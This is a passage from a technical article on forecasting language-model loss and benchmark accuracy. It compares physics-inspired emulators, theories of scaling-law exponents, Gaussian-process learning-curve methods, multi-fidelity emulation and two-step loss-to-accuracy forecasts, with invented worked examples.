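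An AI developer can already apply the residual method to a scaling law, though little of the correction would remain at full size. Eigenvector continuation is harder to apply, even though a developer knows the rule that updates a model's weights during training and can save the weights of every small model. The helium-4 eigenvectors all have 2,775 entries, but a larger AI model has more weights than a smaller one, so mixing the weights of small models can't produce a large one. Also, unlike a ground-state energy, a benchmark score is not the solution of a known equation.

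### Learning the entries of the equation

Even nuclear physicists often can't get the internal states. Cook notes that a single eigenvector from one type of lithium-6 calculation would take more than 1,000 terabytes to store, and many methods calculate energies without producing eigenvectors at all. Parametric matrix models, the subject of Cook's thesis, keep the structure of the equation without needing the eigenvectors.

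If the Hamiltonian has the form H₀ + cH₁, the modeller assumes a much smaller matrix of the same form, M₀ + cM₁, with unknown entries. The modeller then adjusts the entries by gradient descent until the lowest eigenvalue matches the known energies, and can also impose properties of the original matrix, such as symmetry. To predict a new energy, the modeller inserts the new c and calculates the small matrix's lowest eigenvalue.

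In the invented example, the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (−1, −√2c) and (−√2c, 1) has exactly the right lowest eigenvalue for every c, including the negative values where eigenvector continuation failed. Five exact energies are enough to determine the whole curve, even if all five come from positive c, because the eigenvalues of any symmetric 2-by-2 matrix of this form satisfy a quadratic equation with five unknown coefficients. The extrapolation would be less reliable with noisy energies or a matrix of the wrong size.

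Cook gives a similar example with more particles. Eigenvector continuation, trained at five negative values of c, becomes inaccurate at positive values as the number of particles grows, while a suitable 5-by-5 matrix is exact. Cook constructed this matrix from the known answer, so the example proves that a better small matrix exists, but not that training would find it. Many matrices fit the same training energies, and they can give different energies at other values of c.

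Better evidence comes from models that were actually trained. In *Parametric matrix models*, Cook, Jammooa and colleagues (2025) extrapolated energies from simulated quantum computations. A quantum computer follows a system through time in steps, and smaller steps give more accurate energies but need more operations. The exact answer corresponds to a step of zero, which, like a full-size training run, needs more computation than is available. The team gave a parametric matrix model the same mathematical form as the stepping procedure and trained it on results from larger steps. When extrapolated to a step of zero, it predicted all three of the lowest energies more accurately than a neural network and a polynomial did, and its error for the ground state was less than a tenth of theirs.

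The same paper tested whether a model could predict a phase transition, a point at which the character of the ground state changes sharply, in a system of 1,000 sites. All the training data came from settings away from the transition. In those settings, the parametric matrix model and a neural network were about equally accurate, but only the parametric matrix model predicted the sharp change.

The comparison was unequal because Cook and colleagues gave their model the form of the true Hamiltonian and added a term to its training objective to allow for a phase transition. The neural network had neither, and they note that there is no direct way to give it the same information. Neither test included a GP.

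A modeller who doesn't know the form of the equation can still use a parametric matrix model with a general-purpose form. The model is then a data-driven emulator, and the modeller can no longer justify trusting it outside the data by arguing that the same equation holds there.

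## Is there a mechanism behind scaling laws?

An energy balance model can be useful at emissions levels nobody has observed because energy is still conserved there. Developers also know the exact rule that updates a language model's weights, but nobody can use it to predict the final loss without running the training. Theorists have therefore looked for a simpler basis for prediction, such as a property of text or of neural networks that determines how fast loss falls.

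### Three grades of prior knowledge

Theories differ in how much of a curve they determine before anyone fits it to data. A derived law gives both the curve's shape and its constants, like the diffusion equation in Cook's example. A derived shape also comes from theory, but someone has to fit its constants, as Leach and colleagues did for FaIR's energy balance model. An empirical formula, such as the usual scaling law, is supported only by its fit to past data.

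A theory that supplies the exponent of a scaling law makes forecasts less sensitive to noise. On the invented ladder of training runs, the developer fitted all three constants of the correct formula to the last three runs, and an error of 0.01 in the last loss changed the forecast by 0.04. If a theory had supplied the exponent, 0.15, a least-squares fit of the other two constants would have cut that change to 0.01.

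### An exponent from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to deriving a scaling law. It predicts the data exponent, the power at which loss falls with the amount of training text, from two properties of the text.

One property is how much context helps. An ideal predictor that sees only the previous n tokens has a loss equal to the conditional entropy, Hₙ. More context lowers it, and the theory assumes that it approaches its limit as a power of n:

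Hₙ − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The other property is how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the team measured how much more or less often they occur n places apart than they would by chance. The strongest pattern in the resulting table (its largest singular value) weakens with distance:

strength of correlation ∝ n^(−β)

This β has nothing to do with the β in the scaling law, which is the data exponent itself.

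A model has to discover these correlations from a limited amount of text. In P training tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P, so a real one is detectable only if n^(−β) is larger than that. Solving for n gives the greatest distance at which earlier tokens can help the model:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Now suppose the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance. Its loss is then close to that of an ideal predictor with n* tokens of context. Putting n* into the entropy formula gives

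L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

so the data exponent is α_D = γ/(2β). If the model is slow to use the context within its reach, that slower learning sets the exponent instead. The team expects this in shallow networks. In a GPT-2-style transformer, it found that losses at short distances did fall faster than the formula for the total, as the theory requires.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The measured exponents below are given as 95% intervals.

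| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points of the learning curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 12 points (TinyStories) or all 8 (WikiText) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text should make the useful context 3.7 times as long and remove 35% of the loss above H_∞. On WikiText, it should remove 28% of that loss.

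The agreement is good, and a more detailed test also supported the theory. When the team plotted the loss at each context length separately and rescaled the axes using γ and β, the curves nearly coincided. For a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, however, they lined up best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured value. The measured exponent on TinyStories also drifts downwards as larger datasets are added to the fit. Some drift is expected once n* approaches a model's maximum context length, where the formula no longer applies.

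The prediction also depends partly on training. There are too many possible long contexts to estimate Hₙ for them by counting, so the team estimated γ from the losses of its own models, using the one trained on the most text. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Still, a forecaster would need a well-trained model before making the forecast.

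Both γ and the measured exponents come from straight lines fitted on logarithmic axes without subtracting an irreducible loss. This omission affects both in the same way, so they can agree even if neither is the true exponent. Extending the straight line to far more text would eventually predict too low a loss, as the power law without a constant did on the invented ladder.

The predicted exponent for WikiText also has a standard error of 18%. If a theory supplied the ladder's exponent with an error of that size, the forecast would be off by about 0.04 even with perfect data. This is as large as the error that arose when the developer estimated the exponent from slightly noisy runs.

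Most of the GPT-2-style models had 98 million parameters, and the largest had 600 million. Their useful context reached a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take contexts of more than 100,000. The team also trained each model repeatedly on the same text so that only the amount of text would limit performance. In a typical scaling ladder, the limit is compute instead, and the theory gives no exponent for that case.

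### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which it either has or lacks. If the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(a+1)), and models learn the most useful skills first, then the loss remaining after n skills is the sum of the missing skills' contributions, which is proportional to n^(−a).

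If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size and the size exponent is a. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, rarer skills need more text, and the data exponent is a/(a+1). The theory links two exponents that developers usually fit separately.

The link between the two exponents doesn't hold well for Chinchilla, the 2022 family of models behind the usual form of the scaling law. A later refit gives a size exponent of about 0.35 and a data exponent of 0.37, but the theory requires a data exponent of 0.35/1.35, or 0.26. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) shows that the predicted data exponent depends on how a model learns skills. If it learns them one after another at a steady pace, instead of each in a time inversely proportional to its frequency, the data exponent equals a. That would fit Chinchilla better while keeping the premise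 that skills are separate.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for the skills directly. They grouped tokens by which parameters a small model used to predict them, then measured how quickly the groups shrank from the most common to the rarest. The size exponent of the open Pythia models was 0.083, so the slope of this decline should have been −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, because that slope implies an exponent of 0.24, almost three times the observed one.

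The theory's distinctive prediction is that abilities appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. This happened in an artificial task with 500 subtasks, where networks solved each subtask only above a certain size. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

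### Features that share dimensions

Other theories trace scaling laws to the network instead of the text. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) relates loss to a model's width, m, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. Models represent far more words and concepts than they have dimensions, so these features have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. When many feature directions share m dimensions, their squared overlaps average about 1/m. If the overlaps cause the error, loss falls as 1/m, whether or not feature frequencies follow a power law.

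In four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. These models are much larger than those in the other tests, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the measurements concern the model's output layer and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

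A companion theory covers training time. A language model converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. To give one token nearly all the probability, the scores must become large. In the simple model that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, the loss is proportional to 1/s, where s is the scale of the scores. The slope that drives training is proportional to 1/s², so progress slows as s grows:

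ds/dt ∝ 1/s²

The solution is s ∝ t^(1/3), so loss falls as t^(−1/3). If the model trains on each piece of text once, training time is proportional to the number of tokens, so the data exponent is 1/3 for any text in which the next token is fairly predictable.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine these results with a similar argument about depth, ℓ, the number of layers:

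L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

With the best choice of width, depth and amount of text, the part of the loss above L₀ falls as compute to the power −1/6. The exponents come from theory, but the developer has to fit L₀ and the three coefficients. The formula fits the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families. For Chinchilla, Liu and Gore left out the runs with the least training data, which clearly didn't follow it. The smallest runs on a scaling ladder might not follow it either.

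### Where the explanations disagree

| Explanation | Data exponent | Effect of changing the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics (Cagnetta and colleagues) | 0.14 and 0.19 for the texts tested | The exponent changes |
| Discrete skills (Michaud and colleagues) | a/(a+1), where a is the size exponent | Both exponents change together |
| Softmax and superposition (Liu and Gore) | 1/3 | Only the coefficients change |

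The choice of exponent greatly affects an extrapolation. With 100 times as much text, the part of the loss that more text can remove shrinks to between 43% and 52% of its original value with Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents, but to 22% with an exponent of 1/3.

Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right, with the smaller exponents applying early in training and 1/3 later. If so, small runs could give a misleading exponent for large ones. Leaving out the irreducible loss may also be part of the explanation. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that this can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. On the invented ladder, the straight line had an exponent of 0.052 instead of 0.15. Doubling 0.141 and 0.185 gives 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of 1/3.

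Barkeshli and colleagues also report results that are hard to reconcile with either theory. They trained small transformers on random walks around a network of 8,000 points. These data contain no power laws, yet the models still followed a scaling law, with a data exponent of about 0.75, so scaling laws don't require a power law in the text. When they trained on increasingly simplified versions of real language, the size exponent changed steadily, although Liu and Gore expect exponents not to depend on such details. The data exponent stayed near 0.5, which is neither 1/3 nor close to Cagnetta and colleagues' values. These transformers had only two layers and saw 100 tokens at a time, so the results may not tell us much about large models.

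Other papers derive scaling laws for simpler settings. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive how loss depends on width when a model predicts each token from the previous one alone, and their curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects scaling laws to the power law in word frequencies but does not explain the values of the exponents, which are much harder to explain than the power-law form itself.

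### From loss to abilities

All these theories concern pretraining loss, and none predicts accuracy on GSM8K or any other named benchmark. The discrete-skills theory comes closest. In it, a skill that is useful ten times less often needs ten times as much text, or about eight times as many parameters if a is 0.083. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text. But their method for finding skills takes so much compute that they used it only on the smallest Pythia model. A math problem may also need several skills at once, and frequency may not determine the order in which models learn skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes work in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

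Even a perfect forecast of loss might not be enough to predict what a model can do. In their work on superposition, Liu and colleagues warn that models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition may differ in their ability to reason. In the experiments in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), however, loss alone was enough to predict performance on other tasks, whether the models had trained on repeated or paraphrased text.

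### Extrapolating without a cause

A developer might reply that forecasting doesn't require a known mechanism. People predicted eclipses and tides from regular patterns before they could explain them, and a curve that has kept its shape over many powers of ten may well keep it for a few more. The Marin team accurately forecast the loss of the largest Delphi model without relying on any theory of why loss falls.

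This argument is strong if the curve's shape is stable, but developers have had to revise that shape. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and extrapolated to 12 billion. A power law with no constant term for irreducible loss underestimated the loss by 0.50. Adding the constant cut the average error on the larger models from 22% to 6% for one version of the training data, and from 22% to 10% for the other. The constant is there because no model can predict text perfectly, so the better formula already includes some mechanism.

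The usual formula with the constant also has faults. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) report in *Skaling* that it systematically misjudges loss when models are trained on very little or very much text for their size, because it treats the effects of size and text as independent. They remove the bias by adding one more exponent. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the small and large runs grew.

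Whether an extrapolation is successful also depends on its purpose. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* fitted its own formula to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, predicted the loss of models 2 to 20 times larger, and concluded that the formula transfers cleanly. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, compared with 5% on the runs used for fitting. That may be accurate enough for deciding how much text to buy. But on the invented benchmark, a loss forecast 8% too low would give a predicted accuracy of about 80% when the true accuracy is 53%.

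Past runs can show only that a scaling law has held so far, but even an incomplete theory can suggest where it might stop holding. Correlations between tokens in WikiText decay at a different rate beyond a distance of about 32 tokens, so Cagnetta and colleagues' theory implies that the exponent may change once models have enough text to learn from more distant words. Liu and colleagues expect depth to become an important limit above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers rather than increased width. A formula fitted to smaller models would not predict either change.

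## Gaussian processes fitted to learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's score changes as it gets more data or trains for longer. Researchers have often fitted GPs to learning curves to find good hyperparameters, because a forecast of an unfinished run helps them decide whether to continue it. Some newer studies use GPs and related methods to predict results for larger datasets or larger models, which is closer to forecasting a frontier model. Their priors are empirical formulas, averages of past curves, or little more than an assumption of smoothness, and none is mechanistic.

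### Curve shapes as prior means

A medical research team with a few hundred labelled scans may want to know how accurate its classifier would become with thousands. Harvey, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets*, answered this with a GP whose input x is the number of training images. They tried two prior means, based on curves that earlier researchers had fitted without a GP:

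power law: m(x) = (1 − ε) − θ₁ x^θ₂

arctan: m(x) = (2/π) arctan(θ₁πx/2 + θ₂) − ε

In the power law, θ₂ lies between −1 and 0, so the last term shrinks as the dataset grows. Both curves rise towards a ceiling of 1 − ε. The kernel is a squared exponential in the logarithm of x, so the correlation between the Gaussian process's values at two dataset sizes depends on the ratio of those sizes.

About five pilot results can't determine all the settings of such a model, so the team estimated the two θs from the data alone and gave the other settings prior distributions based on judgement. For example, strong correlation should extend only to datasets within a factor of about 1.5 in size, and the ceiling should lie between the best pilot score and a perfect one. Because the correlation has such a short range, a forecast for 50 times as many images is usually little more than the prior mean.

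Six collections of x-rays, ultrasound images and head scans provided 15 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, the team took a vision model pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained only its final layer. They fitted the GP to results from training on 60, 94, 147, 230 and 360 images, then forecast results for up to 720. Nine tasks had enough images to test forecasts for up to 20,000, or 55 times the largest set used for fitting. The score was the AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing.

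The table shows root mean square errors in percentage points, averaged over those nine tasks.

| Forecast | Up to 2 times the data | 2 to 55 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, plain curve | 0.64 | 1.71 |
| Power law, as prior mean of a GP | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Arctan, plain curve | 0.68 | 3.40 |
| Arctan, as prior mean of a GP | 0.69 | 3.14 |

Adding a GP made little difference to accuracy, as the worked example suggests. The choice of formula made almost no difference at short range, but at long range the arctan GP's average error was nearly double the power-law GP's. Most of that gap comes from detecting infiltration (abnormal material in the lungs), where the arctan GP was off by 13.5 points and the power-law GP by 2.1. Without that task, the averages are 1.9 and 1.7. The arctan curve was more accurate for both kinds of pneumonia.

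Choosing the formula with the lower short-range error would have worked for infiltration, where the arctan error was already five times the power law's, but not for one of the heart ultrasound tasks. On that task, arctan had a short-range error of 0.08 points, compared with 2.17 for the power law, but was slightly worse than the power law at long range.

### What the error bars covered

Harvey and colleagues measured coverage on the seven tasks from the two largest collections. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals at 20,000 images.

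| Task | Power law | Power law, no prior distributions | Arctan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest x-ray: atelectasis | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| Chest x-ray: effusion | 49% | 0% | 40% |
| Chest x-ray: infiltration | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Heart ultrasound: PLAX view | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| Heart ultrasound: PSAX view | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart ultrasound: A4C view | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| Heart ultrasound: A2C view | 100% | 100% | 0% |

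The power law's average of 93% looks about right only because it combines intervals that were too wide on six tasks with intervals that were much too narrow on one. The 80% intervals show this more clearly, containing 94% to 100% of the results on six tasks and 0.1% on effusion. Each percentage comes from 100 repetitions that drew images from the same collection, so their results tend to fall inside or outside the intervals together. The evidence therefore amounts to seven learning curves rather than 700.

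On effusion, coverage was 100% at 5,000 images, 94% at 10,000 and 49% at 20,000. As in the nuclear study, error bars from a stationary kernel stop widening while the formula's error can keep growing. A developer who checked coverage only at 14 times the pilot data would have found no problem.

The middle column uses the same formula without the judgement-based prior distributions. The resulting intervals were far too narrow on the three x-ray tasks, probably because the formula fitted the pilot data closely, as it did on the invented ladder. On these tasks, expert judgement about the size of the uncertainty improved coverage as much as the choice of curve did.

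### Learning the shape from other models' curves

Instead of choosing a formula, a forecaster can let the GP learn the shape from other models. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, did this with a multi-output GP, which describes many curves at once and the correlations between them. Their model has two layers:

g ~ GP(0, k_g)

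each learning curve ~ GP(g, k_l)

All the models share the curve g, and each model's curve departs from it. The team rescaled the data to an average of zero and gave g a prior mean of zero, so the emulator is data-driven. They also sorted the models into groups, and the GP learns a position for each group in an abstract space from the data. Groups with nearby positions have similar departures from g.

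The team trained 30 small language models on 10 billion tokens each, one for every combination of five widths (512 to 1,600) and six depths (8 to 48 layers), and grouped them by width. It then hid the learning curves of the larger models and predicted them from the rest. Judging by the reported training compute, the hardest test hid 16 of the 30 curves, those of every model with at least 12 layers and a width of at least 768. The largest remaining model had about 0.4 billion parameters and the largest hidden one about 1.6 billion. Because all the models trained on the same amount of text, the GP had to predict curves for models that used up to four times the largest amount of compute in its training data.

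Its predictions of the final loss were off by 0.07 on average. For comparison, going from 10 to 48 layers at the greatest width lowered the loss by 0.23. A GP with a similar hierarchy but no correlations between groups was off by 0.17. A Bayesian neural network was off by 3.8, more than the loss itself, so beating it means little. The baselines did not include the most obvious alternative, an ordinary scaling law in model size fitted to the same 14 runs.

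This test is also easier than it looks, because every hidden model had a width and a depth that both occurred in the training data. The GP was filling in the missing corner of a width-by-depth grid. Schram and colleagues acknowledge that it can't predict results for a width absent from the training data, because a new width has no learned position. A forecaster could not use it for a model wider than all earlier ones.

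The team's larger aim was to get a scaling law without doing all the runs. It fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes to the lowest loss at each level of compute between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. With all 30 real curves, the slope was −0.056. With 14 real and 16 predicted curves, which needed 21% of the compute, it was −0.043. The standard deviation over ten repetitions was 0.002, far too small to account for the gap. If we extend both lines to 10²³ FLOPs, they give losses of about 1.7 and 2.0. The slope was closer to the all-real value when the team used more compute: −0.052 with 34% and −0.059 with 85%.

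A second experiment predicted how well a translation model with 1.2 billion parameters would do as its training data grew. The GP was fitted to the full curves of two smaller models and the first part of the large model's curve. For translation from English, its typical error was 3.3 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, compared with 5.8 for the other GP and 8.1 for an average of several fitted formulas. But on most of the languages tested, this GP gave the real results a much lower likelihood than the other GP did, which suggests that its error bars were too narrow.

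*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) also treats each model's learning curve as one output of a multi-output GP. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) derives the whole prior from past curves. On a public collection of training curves, the method's ranking against its competitors improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of past curves. Such a prior contains only what past models did, so it cannot inform predictions for a training length or scale that none of them reached.

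### A prior made of synthetic curves

A GP prior has to be a mean plus normally distributed departures from it, so it can't easily represent a belief such as "the loss follows a power law, but the exponent may change once or twice". *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* avoids this restriction by replacing the GP with a neural network. The method needs only a program that draws random curves from the prior. The team drew 1.6 million curves, cut each one at some point, and trained a transformer to predict the rest from the part before the cut. The transformer outputs a probability for each of 1,000 ranges of values. A network that does this well on average has learned to approximate Bayesian updating under that prior, and can then forecast a real curve in one step.

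The synthetic curves use two basic shapes. One is a power law that levels off, y = a(1/x + d)^b, and the other stays flat for a while before it starts to fall. Some curves consist of up to four such pieces, with breaks where the slope changes. Others fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent that researchers have observed in real models. The team drew the parameters at random, added noise, and adjusted the parameter distributions by hand until the curves looked like real ones. The resulting prior is therefore empirical, though much broader than a single formula.

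On 72 image-classification curves, the network's typical error was about 2.8%, compared with 4.1% for the best of five fixed formulas, which joins several power laws smoothly together. On language tasks, the errors were 1.9% and 2.2%, respectively. The team didn't report, as a multiple, how far the forecasts went beyond the data. Most of the curves have the number of training examples or tokens on the horizontal axis, so the forecasts extend the progress of a model of fixed size. The clearest exception is a set of 24 curves for small GPT models of different widths, where the network's error was 2.6%, compared with 3.0% for the joined power laws.

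The error bars were better than those of most other methods but still poor. Across four groups of data, stated confidence levels typically differed from actual frequencies by 23 to 34 percentage points, depending on the group. Predictions for points on the same curve tend to miss together, which may explain part of the gap.

When a synthetic curve had breaks and only fell, the team always made the cut within its last piece, which matters a great deal for forecasting. The network never saw a falling curve change slope after the cut, so it learned to continue the present trend. The team chose this design because allowing for unexpected breaks produced very wide error bars and poor predictions. The choice is reasonable if the aim is a low average error, but a safety team may care most about a change that the small models showed no sign of, and this prior gives such a change almost no probability.

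*ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) describes a newer network of this type, whose synthetic curves include diverging training runs and heavy-tailed noise. It is again meant to find good hyperparameters by continuing unfinished runs, so it wasn't tested on predicting larger models.

### Linking cheap runs to expensive ones

Emulator builders often have two versions of a simulator, a cheap, coarse one and an expensive, detailed one. In 2000, Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a model, now called multi-fidelity emulation, that combines many runs of the cheap version with a few of the expensive one:

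f_high(x) = ρ f_low(x) + δ(x)

Here ρ is a scale factor and δ is a GP for the remaining difference. The low-compute runs provide most of the shape, and the high-compute runs determine ρ and δ.

Suppose a developer wants to know how the share of code in the training text affects a large model's loss. The developer trains three small models but only two large ones, because small models cost less to train.

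| Share of code | Small model's loss | Large model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 20% | 2.80 | not trained |
| 40% | 2.90 | 2.42 |

If δ is constant, the two large runs give the equations 2.50 = 3.00ρ + δ and 2.42 = 2.90ρ + δ, so ρ = 0.8 and δ = 0.10. The prediction for a large model with 20% code is then 0.8 × 2.80 + 0.10 = 2.34. A straight line between the two large runs would have given 2.46 and missed the dip. If the developer then trained that model and measured 2.37, δ at 20% would be 0.13, and the GP would raise its predictions for similar shares of code.

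With only the first large run, the developer could not separate ρ from δ. The values ρ = 0.8 and δ = 0.10 fit that run, but so do ρ = 0.5 and δ = 1.00, which would give 2.40 at 20% code. Someone forecasting the first model at a new scale has no large runs to rule out any pair of values, so the prediction depends entirely on the prior for ρ and δ.

The forecaster could reuse ρ and δ from earlier steps in scale. On the invented ladder of training runs, the loss after each tenfold increase in compute is ρ = 0.708 times the previous loss plus δ = 0.526. Three runs are enough to calculate both values, and applying the rule twice to the last run gives 2.08, the correct loss at the target. But assuming that ρ and δ stay the same at every step makes the multi-fidelity model equivalent to a power law with an irreducible loss, which here is 0.526/(1 − 0.708) = 1.8. The forecast is therefore no more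 trustworthy than that scaling law.

Studies that use cheap runs to guide expensive ones usually have some expensive runs to learn from. Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixture Optimization*, trained 472 language models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters on different mixtures of Wikipedia, books, code and other text. Their GP treats model size as one more input instead of using ρ and δ. Its prior mean is linear, so that performance can improve steadily with size and training time, and its kernel is a product of three squared-exponential kernels:

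k = k_mixture × k_size × k_steps

Because the three are multiplied, two runs are strongly correlated only if they are similar in all three respects. A small model's results therefore help the GP predict those of a large model with the same mixture, but less so as the gap in size grows.

The GP chose which run to do next, with the aim of finding the best mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model using the least compute. It did so 2.6 times faster than Hyperband, a standard method that stops unpromising runs early, and 3.3 times faster than random search. Both baselines used only models of the target size. The GP could also choose runs at the target size whenever they seemed worth the compute, so the test did not require it to extrapolate beyond the available scales. The paper reports no prediction error for the GP. To avoid training a new model for each run the GP chose, the team ran the whole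 search on another emulator, a neural network fitted to 422 of the real runs.

In a separate experiment, Yen and colleagues used a small neural network to predict the results of half the 1-billion-parameter runs. Trained on the other half alone, it explained 68% of the variation in loss on scientific papers. Adding the 700-million-parameter runs raised this to 92%, and adding all the smaller models raised it only to 93%, so the much smaller runs added almost nothing. But the team always included 34 runs at the target size, so they did not measure how well the network would have predicted the results from the smaller models alone.

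*Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used scaled-down recommendation models at Meta to predict whether a change would improve the full-size ones. The GP takes its prior from past training curves and predicts where the small model's curve will end, not how the result will change with size. It reduced the error by 15% compared with using the small model's result directly, in a test of only 14 changes on one system. On a larger system, with 7 changes, the reduction was between 10% and 67%, depending on the quantity predicted. The team needed a set of earlier changes with known full-size results to choose which scaled-down versions to trust.

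### Changing only the prior

Measuring how much a prior matters requires changing only the prior. Harvey and colleagues did this when they compared the power law with arctan using the same data, kernel and fitting method. In the synthetic-curve study, the team ran another such test by training the same network several times, each time on a different selection of synthetic curves, and measuring its typical error on four groups of real curves.

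| Curves in the prior | Image tasks | Language tasks | LLM training runs | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling power law only | 6.4% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 13.1% |
| Delayed power law only | 5.0% | 2.7% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Both | 3.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Both, with breaks | 3.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Both, with breaks and rises | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

A broader prior usually helped, and the choice between two plausible formulas could more than double the error. But broadening the prior to allow rising curves made forecasts worse on the language tasks, whose real curves were simple. The result depends on how well the prior matches the test curves. The team had shaped its prior by looking at real curves from several fields, which a forecaster can't do for scales nobody has reached.

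The same paper tried a GP whose kernel was a neural network fitted to each curve, using no information about scaling laws. Its errors were roughly 3.5 to 7 times as large as those of the synthetic-curve network, even with some impossible negative predictions left out. This agrees with the climate results, where the plain GP did badly when trained on the past alone. But the two methods differ in more than their priors, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in error is due to the prior.

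Both controlled comparisons test one empirical formula against another. Neither includes a prior mean with theoretically derived exponents, such as Liu and Gore's, or a constant mean with the same kernel. The extrapolation distances are also short by the standards of AI forecasting. Schram and colleagues' hardest test extrapolated to four times the compute. Harvey and colleagues extrapolated to 55 times the data, but for image classifiers in which only the last layer was trained. The largest Delphi model, by contrast, used about 250 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Because the Delphi ladder is public, someone could fit GPs with the same kernel and different prior means to its small runs, then compare their forecasts and coverage on the seven larger ones.

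## Predicting benchmark accuracy with a fitted formula

The longest extrapolations in AI don't use a GP. Developers fit a formula to a scaling ladder and calculate its value at the target. A GP with that formula as its prior mean would predict about the same value, because its correction to the formula would have shrunk to almost nothing that far from the data. Developers predict benchmark accuracy in two main ways. The two-step method predicts a loss and then converts it into accuracy, while the direct method fits accuracy to training compute.

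### From compute to loss to accuracy

The two-step method usually starts with a task loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to a benchmark's correct answers. Task loss tends to fall steadily even among small models whose accuracy is still at the floor. The first step fits it with a power law in the training compute C:

task loss = E + A/C^α

The second step converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

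accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(k(task loss − L₀)))

Here b is the floor, which is 25% for questions with four options, and b + a is the ceiling. L₀ is the task loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is. The developer fits all seven constants separately for each benchmark.

Suppose that for an invented benchmark the fits give

task loss = 0.5 + 0.7 (C/10²⁰)^(−0.15)

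accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(10(task loss − 0.8)))

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.20 | 26.3% |
| 10²¹ | 1.00 | 34.3% |
| 10²² | 0.85 | 53.2% |
| 10²⁴ (target) | 0.68 | 83.2% |

Suppose these formulas are correct, but the developer's estimates are slightly off. If the predicted task loss at the target is 5% too high, the accuracy forecast drops to 78.4%. If the developer instead underestimates the steepness as 8, the forecast is 79.7%. With both errors, it is 75.5%. But if the task loss is 5% too low and the steepness is 8, the errors almost cancel and the forecast is 83.5%, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that either step was right.

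### GPT-4, Llama 3 and model ladders

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast of this general kind. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's loss on the company's own code. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The report describes the forecast as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

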